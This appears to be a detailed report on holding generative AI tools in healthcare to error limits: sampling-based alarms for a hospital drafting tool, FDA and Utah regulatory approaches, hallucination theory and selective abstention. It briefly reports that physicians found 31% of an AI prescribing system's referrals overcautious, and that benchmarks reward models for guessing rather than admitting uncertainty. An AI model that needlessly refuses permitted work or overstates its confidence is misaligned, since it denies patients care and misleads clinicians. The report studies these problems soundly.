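Reviewers may also become less careful. At the same meeting, Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large US radiology practice, described a study in which experts checked 3,000 AI-drafted radiology reports. They found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the drafts and in about 1% after radiologists had edited them, so the radiologists caught roughly 79%. (The minutes also give 0.5% for the edited reports, without explaining the difference.) If the radiologists caught only half, 2.4% of the finished reports would contain such an error, even if the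 drafts were no worse. The hospital therefore has to keep checking signed summaries as well as drafts.

### Alarm levels and stop rules

Each month, the hospital draws 400 of its 10,000 drafts at random, and clinicians grade them as they did in the original test. At ten minutes a draft, grading takes about 67 hours. The hospital then compares the number of faulty drafts with an alarm level and follows a rule it wrote before release.

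If the true error rate is exactly 2.5%, the sample will contain 10 faulty drafts on average, but the count will vary by chance. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events, gives the probability of each count from the average alone. With an average of 10, a count of 16 or more occurs in about 5% of months, so the hospital could set its alarm at 16. The table shows how often the alarm would sound at different error rates.

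| True error rate in drafts | Average number in 400 | Chance of an alarm in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6 | Under 0.1% |
| 2.5% | 10 | 5% |
| 3.75% | 15 | 43% |
| 5% | 20 | 84% |

An alarm at 14 would catch a doubling from 2.5% to 5% in 93% of months, but would give a false alarm in 14% of months. The hospital can improve one figure without worsening the other only by grading more drafts. With 800 drafts and an alarm at 28, false alarms stay at about 5% and the chance of catching a doubling rises to 98%.

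With a 5% monthly false alarm rate, a tool exactly at its limit has about a 45% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. The hospital can grade a second sample before it does anything drastic. Both samples would reach 16 errors only about 0.2% of the time if the tool's true error rate were 2.5%, but 71% of the time if it were 5%.

An alarm based on the limit is slow to detect a good tool getting worse. If the rate doubles from 1.5% to 3%, the count reaches 16 in only about 16% of months. A lower warning level, based on the tool's own record, helps here. A count of 11 or more is unusual at 1.5% (about 4% of months) but likely at 3% (65%). An illustrative rule might combine the levels:

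| Faulty drafts among the 400 | Response |
|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Continue |
| 11 to 15 | Look for a ward, type of patient or recent change that explains the errors |
| 16 to 24 | Restrict the tool to short, planned stays and grade another 400 drafts within a week |
| 25 or more, or 16 or more in the second sample | Roll back to the previous version if an update caused the rise; otherwise stop |
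| Any error on the short list of the most dangerous | Investigate the same day |

The hospital should write its stop rule in advance because, once an alarm has sounded, the vendor can always blame an unlucky sample and managers will not want to lose the time the tool saves. Stopping the tool would add about 1,700 hours of work a month, or roughly ten full-time staff, because staff would have to write every summary instead of spending five minutes checking each draft. A hospital that has already given those people other work can't follow its own rule. The hospital could keep a few wards writing their own summaries, which would also show whether the staff's 1% error rate still holds.

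### Errors too rare for the sample

Suppose the tool describes an operation that never took place in 0.01% of drafts, or one draft a month. A sample of 400 would include that draft in only about 4% of months. If an update made the error ten times as common, the sample would still miss it in two months out of three. Finding no such errors in a month's sample shows only that the true rate is probably below 0.75%, or 75 patients a month.

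Ordinary code can check every draft for some rare errors, such as a missing blood thinner. For errors that a person has to read the draft to find, hospitals could pool their results. If 200 hospitals used the tool and each graded 400 drafts a month, they would expect eight of these errors among the 80,000 drafts. An alarm set to go off at 14 or more would do so in about 3% of months when the error rate had not changed, and in about 73% of months if the error rate had doubled.

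*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes a shared registry for hospitals that use the same device. Comparing hospitals would help to separate faults in the product from faults in how one hospital uses it. But the error counts are of little use unless every hospital defines the error in the same way and runs the same version.

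### When another company updates the model

If the company behind a product's foundation model changes that model, the hospital's test results no longer describe the product, and the vendor may not know about the change. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities.

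Present US quality rules require a maker to verify a device again after changing its design. Lenz points out that a generative device's performance can drift without any discrete change, so nothing would trigger a new check. According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering several ways to control changes, from the maker recording a change in its own quality system to the FDA authorising it beforehand. The FDA could also approve a list of expected changes in advance, as it did for the insulin app UpDoc. The maker has to submit that list with its first application, so it has to foresee what the model developer will do.

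The FDA also suggests that model developers could file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite in their applications. Innolitics notes that a file could include the developer's commitments about updates. But filing would be voluntary, and a developer with millions of other customers has little reason to delay an update for a few medical products.

The hospital's contract could require the vendor to keep the hospital on a fixed model version, give a month's notice of any change and leave the old version running until the hospital has tested the new one. For that test, both versions could draft summaries from the same 400 records, and graders could assess the drafts without knowing which version wrote them. The hospital could also run its check on old records with known medicine lists every night instead of every week, in case the vendor changes the model without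 notice.

### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA's discussion paper asks whether the agency should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after release. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's note, lists three possible methods:

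- repeating the benchmark tests from time to time, against thresholds set in advance;
- having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs;
- watching for drift caused by changes in the patients, the data or the underlying model.

Repeating a benchmark can show that an updated model has got worse, but it can miss problems caused by a change in patients because its questions stay the same. Clinicians' reviews cover both kinds of change, but they are slow and expensive. Automatic drift monitoring can quickly show that inputs or outputs look different, but a person still has to check whether errors have increased.

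The case for accepting weaker evidence before release and relying on monitoring afterward is that no test can cover everything people will type into an open-ended system, and that patients lose out while a useful device waits for approval. The harm this could cause depends on the kind of error. Suppose the hospital had accepted its tool on thin evidence and the true error rate in drafts was 5%. The alarm at 16 would take 1.2 months to sound on average. By then, the tool would have produced about 300 more faulty drafts than the limit allows, and if clinicians caught 60% of them, about 120 would have reached patients. A regulator might accept that for a tool with large benefits. But if the tool made a fatal error in one draft in 10,000, monitoring at one hospital might not sound an alarm for years, so it can't make up for a weak test before release.

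There are also doubts about whether the monitoring would happen. Lenz writes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after release to settle some questions about effectiveness, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to do this. She adds that the controls after release may need new legal powers. The FDA can already order makers to study some marketed devices, but Coleman and Pencina note that the agency has called this authority limited and says it lacks the resources to do much more of this work.

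The FDA has required monitoring as a condition of authorisation before. In April 2024, it authorised AI software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and required makers of such software to have a plan for managing its performance after release. Craven (2024), in *Generative AI*, reports that an FDA official offered this requirement as a possible model for generative devices. The FDA's advisers suggested adding regular reviews of chat transcripts and a central database of errors sorted by seriousness.

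### The 2025 consultation

The FDA had asked more broadly in 2025 how to measure the performance of all AI-enabled devices in real use. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, it wanted strategies for detecting changes in both inputs and outputs. MedTech Dive reported that the agency received more than 100 comments and that commenters disagreed about who should do the work.

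Device makers opposed universal monitoring requirements. AdvaMed, their largest lobby group, argued that existing quality rules already cover surveillance and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that locked models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring after release. Locking a model does remove one cause of drift, but the drafting tool in the earlier example went from 1.6% to 2.75% without any change to its software. A maker that rents its model from another company may also be unable to keep it locked.

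Hospitals wanted makers to do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asked for standards that would include "thresholds for further evaluation", which are effectively alarm levels. It noted that the FDA's form for reporting harm has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for problems specific to AI, such as a mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients. But the association also asked the FDA to exempt clinical decision support and administrative software from any monitoring standards. That exemption would cover the hospital's drafting tool, even though the association says that hospitals struggle to find flaws in such systems themselves.

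Patients asked for monitoring they could see. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed, which ordinary reports rarely record. The hospital could count some of these effects, for example by logging each call from a family doctor who can't make sense of a summary.

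In its 2026 paper, the FDA leaned towards the hospitals' position. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for monitoring, although clinicians, hospitals and others might also have a role. Hospitals will have to do some of the work whatever the FDA decides, because only they can check how carefully their clinicians read the drafts.

### Utah's staged release

At the FDA's 2024 meeting, Steven Posnack suggested a phase of limited use between a device's approval and its nationwide release. Utah has since tried a staged release with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. State law normally requires a licensed professional to do this, but a state office can waive rules for supervised trials of AI.

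The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. Doctronic's system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on an approved list, which includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It may not start a new treatment, change an old one or renew controlled drugs. Physicians' review decreases in stages:

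| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Some published accounts differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported 250 reviews for each drug class, which would be a much stricter test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would sample only 10% of cases in phase 2.

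The agreement requires monthly reports on measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no required level for any of them. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Utah can therefore stop the trial, but it has published no rule for when it would.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension, saying that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because physicians were still approving every renewal in phase 1. It said the state could change or cancel the trial "if safety benchmarks are not met". The FDA signalled that it did not plan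 to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

About three months into its AI prescribing pilot, Utah reported no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main results for the first five months, which came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

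Fierce Healthcare reports a higher figure, with 97% of renewals passing after a second physician reviewed the cases that the first did not approve. The second review could only raise the score, because nobody rechecked the 91% that the first physician had approved, some of which might also have failed. The sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has since begun an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. That is encouraging, but it compares the AI with typical clinicians and doesn't show how often a renewal would harm someone.

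The American College of Physicians (2026) made a similar objection in June, writing that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. The reviewing physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI fails to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer may approve the renewal without knowing that anything is missing, and the case will count as agreement. In a stronger test, a physician would interview a sample of the patients separately and compare the two histories.

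Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supported suspension, objected to the stages themselves. It warned that review would become occasional and that physicians under pressure could rubber-stamp the AI's decisions. A fixed percentage is a poor way to choose the sample size, though sampling is not a flaw in itself. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month in phase 3 and 10 of them were dangerous, reviewing 5% would find at least one of the 10 in only about 39% of months, and reviewing 10% would do so in about 63%. A programme with 100,000 renewals a month could learn much more from reviewing 1%, because that would be 1,000 prescriptions.

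During the trial, the state removed one drug from the list, tightened the requirements on access to health records and set up a joint working group with the licensing board. Doctronic may also change the system in response to the overcautious referrals. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the reviews done so far would then apply to an earlier version, so the count of 250 should start again.

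The trial was still in phase 1 in August 2026. The 12-month agreement was due to end in October unless the state granted the one extension allowed. By then, the state's programme had grown to include trials by four companies, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

### Error budgets

A hospital could adapt a method that software companies use to keep a service within an error limit. Engineers at Google popularised it for keeping websites available. A team first sets a target, such as having the service work 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, is its error budget. While some of the budget is left, the team may release new features, which always carry some risk of failure. Once it runs out, the team stops releasing features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target.

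For the hospital, a limit of 1% on signed summaries gives a budget of 100 faulty summaries a month, or 300 a quarter. If it used 80 in the first month and 150 in the second, after the vendor changed a prompt, it would have 70 left for the third. The hospital would then not allow another prompt change or add a new ward, and it might have a second clinician read the summaries of long stays. Because of the budget, the hospital would respond before it broke its quarterly limit.

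The hospital has to estimate its errors from a sample, whereas engineers can measure an outage directly. If graders find four faulty summaries among 400 signed ones, the best estimate for the month is 100, but the true number could be anywhere from about 27 to 255. Over a quarter, 12 faulty summaries among 1,200 give an estimate of 300 and a range of about 155 to 520, which is narrower relative to the estimate. The hospital should therefore base its decisions on the quarter's total and use the monthly alarm to catch sudden rises.

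An error budget also allows a team a certain number of errors, which is easier to defend when an error takes a website down for ten minutes than when a patient has a stroke. The hospital could exclude the most dangerous errors from the budget and investigate every one, even when budget remains. The people who want to expand the tool's use should not choose or grade the sample, since careless grading would make the budget last longer.

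## Whether open-ended generation can be held to an error limit

The hospital can hold its drafting tool to an error limit because every draft does the same job and can be checked against the patient's record. A general-purpose chatbot has neither advantage. One person may ask it about a rash, a tax form and a wedding speech, and it isn't obvious that any single error rate could describe its answers.

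### The case against a limit

Testers can only estimate an error rate by sampling the population of cases it describes, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot. A developer could sample last month's conversations, but next month's users will ask different things, partly because of what the chatbot told them last month. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, note that regulators can't track how often people use a medical model outside its approved purpose.

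Suppose a health chatbot is wrong on 1% of questions about common medicines and 15% of questions about rare diseases. If rare diseases make up 5% of its questions and common medicines the rest, its overall error rate is 1.7%. If a patients' forum then recommends the chatbot and the share of rare-disease questions rises to 30%, the error rate becomes 5.2%, although the software hasn't changed. A hospital can see which patients it admits, but a chatbot's users determine its mix of questions.

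Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. Physicians disagreed in more than a fifth of the HealthBench cases, so whether a chatbot met a 2% limit on such answers would depend heavily on who graded them. Rare but serious errors are also a problem because confirming a rate of one in 100,000 requires checking about 300,000 outputs.

Disagreement and rare errors affect narrow tools too, and the hospital can partly deal with them by choosing its grading rule in advance and using ordinary code to check for the worst mistakes. The changing mix of questions is the most serious objection for a chatbot, because more careful grading does not help with it.

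### What the theory rules out

Some writers argue that hallucinations are inevitable, which would rule out a limit of zero and perhaps any strict limit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on errors that seems to support this view, but it rejects the conclusion that hallucinations are inevitable. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

Their proof concerns a base model, which is a language model after the first stage of training, when it has learned to imitate a large body of text. They turn this model into a judge of whether statements are valid. Half of the statements it judges come from the training text and half are plausible errors. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a set threshold. The bound links the judge's mistakes to the model's own output:

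error rate of the output ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration gap

The calibration gap measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge is wrong 10% of the time on such questions, the model's error rate on them must be at least 19.5% minus the calibration gap.

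A model that misjudges whether statements of some kind are true will also produce false ones, at roughly twice that error rate or more. In the extreme case, a model that knows nothing about birthdays would be wrong half the time when judging whether a given date is correct, but nearly always wrong when naming a date itself.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many never appear.

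The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The model is well calibrated, which the first stage of training encourages. Later training can change this.
- The training text contains no errors. Real text does, so real models may do worse.
- There are many more wrong answers than valid ones. Otherwise the second term cancels much of the bound.
- Every output is either valid or an error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with ten.

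An error limit also depends on how errors are defined. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala had no notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 bound also covers plain falsehoods.

A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it no longer imitates ordinary text, so its calibration gap is large and the bound doesn't rule out an error rate of zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model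 can abstain.

The theory therefore rules out a strict error limit for a calibrated base model that must answer every question about obscure facts, but it allows one on the answers a system chooses to give. It also hardly applies to the drafting tool, which copies a patient's medicines from the record and doesn't need to have seen them in training.

### The comparison with licensing

Regulators license doctors without testing them on every case they will meet. They use exams to sample a doctor's knowledge and years of supervised work to sample their judgment. The FDA's competency approach borrows from this, and the comparison answers the objection that nobody can list all the inputs a generative system will receive. But no licensing body states how often a doctor may be wrong, so the comparison supports approving a system without a numerical error limit better than it supports setting one.

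It also assumes that different doctors make different mistakes. Suppose an exam has no question about a rare drug reaction that 2% of doctors would fail to recognise. If 1,000 patients with the reaction see 1,000 different doctors, about 20 will go undiagnosed. If all 1,000 consult copies of one model, probably either none or nearly all will go undiagnosed. A 2% chance that the model has this gap gives the same average of 20, but a hospital can't rely on that average for planning because the actual number is unlikely to be close to it.

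Language models also have less predictable gaps in ability than people. A doctor who can adjust treatment for heart failure can almost certainly count tablets. But when Kalai and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten tries. A related model that worked through the letters one by one correctly answered "1".

Exam scores can also overstate clinical skill. Ong and colleagues cite a study by Hager and others in which leading open models, tested on real cases, did worse than clinicians at diagnosing patients, interpreting laboratory results and following guidelines. Current models are much stronger, so the size of that gap is out of date, but a regulator would still need to test a new model on real cases as well as exam questions.

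A careless doctor can be sued or lose their licence, and that threat affects every decision they make, but a model faces neither penalty. Its maker can be liable, as Google was in Munich, but a company with millions of users can treat occasional damages as a running cost. Licensing relies on supervision, discipline and personal responsibility, so a software maker has to replace these with safeguards such as human review, monitoring and a contract that makes it pay for errors.

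### Narrowing the scope

A developer can also narrow the task until its error rate is meaningful. Ong and colleagues expect benchmarks to be easier to develop for applications with a narrow clinical use than for those with a broad one. For example, if a tool only answers questions about the doses of 200 listed medicines, testers can sample those questions fairly and check the answers against a reference, whereas a tool that answers any health question has no natural test population.

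The software has to enforce the narrow scope. If the hospital's drafting tool has a text box where clinicians can type anything, some will ask it for treatment advice, and the hospital can't use the limit on drafts to judge how good that advice is. The hospital could remove the box, so that the tool accepts only a patient's record and returns only a summary.

However, when a tool's scope is narrow, people with questions outside it may turn to a general chatbot that nobody has tested. The tool's error rate can look excellent even when its users get their worst answers elsewhere, so a deployer should record how often the tool turns people away and what they do next.

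### Rewarding "I don't know"

Abstention is only useful if models do it when they should, and Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

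p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the target t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 at 90%. The rule is equivalent to the threshold for sending a patient to an emergency department, with the penalty as the harm of a mistake and the point as the benefit of a right answer.

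Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harms in a general benchmark, because the harms depend on the application and its users. A hospital could match them because it has one application and knows its users. A target of 97.5% would mean a penalty of 39 points.

A confidence target is stricter than the corresponding error limit because it applies to each answer, not just the average. Suppose a tool has 99% confidence in 900 answers and 90% confidence in another 100, and these confidence levels are accurate. If it gives all 1,000 answers, about 19 will be wrong, or 1.9%, which meets a 2.5% limit. A 97.5% confidence target would withhold the 100 less certain answers, so people who ask hard questions would not receive answers with a 10% chance of being wrong.

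### Choosing a cut-off

A deployer doesn't have to rely on the model to abstain at the right time. It can add a filter that withholds doubtful outputs, a method called selective answering:

1. Score every output for confidence. One method has the model answer the same question ten times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning.
2. Have people grade a random batch of outputs, called the calibration set.
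3. Try several cut-offs. For each, count the errors among the outputs that score above it and calculate the upper confidence bound. Choose the cut-off that keeps the most outputs while the bound stays within the limit.
4. Report the coverage, which is the share of outputs the system keeps, alongside the limit.

The score doesn't need to be an accurate probability, as long as wrong outputs tend to score lower than right ones. This matters because models' stated confidence can be far off. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs*, found average confidence of 74% to 97% on tasks where the actual error rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

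Suppose the hospital has a weaker drafting tool that makes a major error in 3.5% of drafts, above the 2.5% limit. Clinicians grade 2,000 of its drafts, and the hospital tries three cut-offs:

| Drafts kept | Faulty drafts among them | Error rate | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (all) | 70 | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| 1,700 | 38 | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| 1,400 | 20 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Only the strictest cut-off passes. Trying three cut-offs gives three chances to pass by luck, so the hospital should split the allowed 5% chance of a mistake among them. This raises the bound for the strictest cut-off to 2.3%, which is still within the limit.

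Coverage is 70%, so the tool would draft 7,000 summaries a month and leave 3,000 for staff to write. At 15 minutes to write a summary and five to check a draft, staff would spend about 1,330 hours a month, compared with 2,500 without the tool and 833 if it drafted everything. The real saving would be smaller, because staff would still write the summaries for many of the most complicated patients.

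Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove that, at a confidence level chosen in advance, this kind of procedure either picks a cut-off that keeps the true error rate among accepted answers within the limit or reports that no cut-off meets it. They tested it on seven open models of modest size, using 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test questions.

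On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, the models were wrong 9% to 17% of the time when they answered everything. With a 10% limit, they answered between 52% and nearly 100% of the questions. With a 5% limit, they answered 24% to 72% in the runs that found a cut-off. For one model, only one run out of 100 found a cut-off, and the error rate in that run was 5.7%.

That breach is consistent with the proof, since the 99 runs without a cut-off count as correct results. But a developer who kept drawing new calibration sets until one produced a cut-off would be picking a lucky set, like a vendor who retests a tool until it passes. The experiments also searched for cut-offs among the calibration scores themselves, a shortcut that the proof doesn't strictly cover.

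People did not grade the TriviaQA answers either. An automatic measure counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the reference answer, so the guarantee applies to correctness as scored by that measure. An answer worded like the reference but with the wrong year might count as correct. Anyone who adopts the method for patient letters would have to pay for human grading or correct for the automatic measure's errors.

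Kotte gives the smallest share of outputs that a system must withhold to meet a limit, assuming perfect scores that single out the wrong outputs:

least share withheld = (error rate − limit) ÷ (1 − limit)

For the hospital's weaker tool, this is 0.01 ÷ 0.975, or about 1%. The filter in the example withheld 30%, partly because the score ranked drafts imperfectly and partly because the hospital had to allow for a limited sample. A better confidence score could therefore let the hospital use many of the withheld drafts without any change to the model. In Kotte's tests of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, no method certified more than 80 at the stricter limits, mostly because the models' error rates were far above those limits.

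### Limits on single claims

Withholding a whole answer because of one doubtful sentence is wasteful. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe a small add-on model that uses a language model's internal signals to mark each claim in an answer and estimate how uncertain that claim is. They trained it on 20 further answers to each question, measuring a claim's uncertainty by the share of those answers that contradicted it.

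Five people judged 2,000 of the claims, and 18.6% were wrong. Dropping the least certain 20% of claims reduced the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. Keeping only 60% reduced it to 7.9%, and keeping 40% to 6.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a 10% error limit corresponds to coverage of about 80%. By Kotte's formula, perfect scores would have required dropping only 9.6% of the claims to meet that limit. SpanUQ dropped about twice as many, and about half of those were true.

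The 80% figure comes straight from a curve and does not include the safety margin that Dong and Shinnou build in. With about 1,600 claims kept, a measured error rate of 10.5% is compatible with a true rate of nearly 12%. A hospital that wanted assurance that the rate was at most 10% would have to drop more claims.

A 10% limit per claim is also very loose for a document. The filter would remove four claims from a 20-claim summary, and if errors fell at random among the remaining 16, about 81% of summaries would still contain a wrong claim. The filter would also omit some needed information to avoid possible hallucinations. Leaving the doubtful claims in the draft and highlighting them for the clinician would be safer, provided clinicians still read the rest.

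SpanUQ can't detect an error that the model confidently repeats in every answer, because the method treats agreement between answers as a sign of truth. This probably explains some of the 6.3% error rate that remained among the most certain claims. SpanUQ also needs access to the model's internal signals, which a hospital that rents a model from another company usually lacks.

### When live questions differ from the graded ones

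Guarantees of this kind hold only if the live questions and the calibration set are alike, as if drawn at random from the same pool. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) calculates how far the error rate can exceed the limit when they are not. If one live question in ten is of a kind missing from the calibration set, the share of questions answered wrongly can be up to ten percentage points above the limit. The paper's guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, so a particular hospital's cut-off could produce an error rate above the limit even if the kinds of questions stay the same.

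Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another, in 16 pairings where the model's error rate was above the limit. The live error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of them, and adjusting the cut-off automatically as results came in didn't help. A monitor that received a grade for every answer, including those withheld from users, correctly certified none of the 16 pairings. A deployer therefore has to keep grading outputs that its users never see, which is expensive.

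Smaller changes can also push errors over the limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) kept the same kinds of question but changed their proportions, and the standard method exceeded a 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. They also tried a separate cut-off for each subject and level of difficulty. On school science questions, this kept two of their three models within the limit in all 500 trials, but the share of questions those models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single cut-off. On a harder set of questions, the same two models either declined every question or slightly exceeded the limit in a group.

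Separate cut-offs also require at least 119 graded drafts in every group, all faultless, to meet a 2.5% limit, and more if the hospital tests several groups at once. The hospital also has to identify the relevant groups in advance. A cut-off for each ward won't help if the errors are concentrated among patients whose records came from another hospital.

Users can also get around a cut-off. Someone who gets "I don't know" may reword the question until the system answers. The answered questions then include many that the system would have declined in their original form, and the calibration set contains nothing like them. The system could make this harder by keeping a record of the refusal for the rest of the conversation.

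### Alternatives to a number

When nobody can estimate an error rate, a regulator can ban the use outright, as some participants in the MHRA's hallucination workshop proposed for severe risks. A ban is clear and needs no measurement, but it denies people any benefit from the tool and depends on enforcement. Ong and colleagues report that developers keep releasing public health applications without approval, although these meet the EU and US definitions of a medical device.

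Process duties require a maker or hospital to assess risks, review outputs, keep logs and report incidents. A tool that is wrong one time in ten can satisfy all of these duties, as the NHS safety standards show. But the logs and reviews provide data for estimating an error rate, so a regulator that can't yet set a limit can use process duties to work out what it should be.

Disclosure leaves the decision to the buyer or user. It works best when the buyer is a hospital that can compare products, and when every vendor states the error definition, the unit and the coverage. It does little to help people like the shop owners who relied on New York's chatbot.

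Liability has an advantage over the other methods because it gives the company a reason to prevent even errors that nobody foresaw or tested for. But someone has to notice the error and trace it. Ong and colleagues warn that an AI scribe's uncorrected hallucinations can pass into later notes and cause errors that nobody can trace to their source, and that voluntary reports from clinicians miss some harms. Courts also need a standard of care. Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. A published error limit could supply such evidence.

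Unlike these methods, an error limit gives the hospital a point at which to switch the tool off, as long as the hospital can measure the error rate. For a general chatbot, bans on specific uses and liability for harm will probably protect people more than an overall error limit, because a change in the questions users ask could move the company above or below the limit.

### Where a limit means something

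| How much a limit means | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | Copying a medicine list, checking that cited cases exist, sorting documents as relevant or not | Testers can sample the inputs, and people agree on the right answer |
| Partly meaningful | The narrative of a discharge summary, captions, translations, summaries of asylum interviews | A source exists to check against, but graders must judge what matters |
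| Empty | All of a general chatbot's answers taken together, poems and stories | Users choose the questions, or there is no correct answer |

Captioning and translation show that a numerical error limit can work in the middle group when trained evaluators follow a shared scoring system. The limit applies only to the kind of document tested and to graders who follow the same rules, and it needs regular checks on new samples. For the hospital, "a major error in no more than 2.5% of drafts" is a useful rule for its own discharge summaries. Because the result doesn't describe the model in general, another hospital shouldn't copy it without running its own test.

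Even if an overall error limit would be meaningless, a developer can set one for part of what a chatbot does. It can't sample every possible question, but it can build a filter that recognises messages describing an emergency, and test how often the chatbot wrongly tells those people to wait. The test also has to include emergencies that the filter fails to recognise. Suppose the filter recognises 90% of emergencies, and the chatbot correctly advises 97% of those people but only 70% of the others. The chatbot would miss 5.7% of all emergencies, which is over the 5% trauma norm. Testing only the recognised messages would give 3%.
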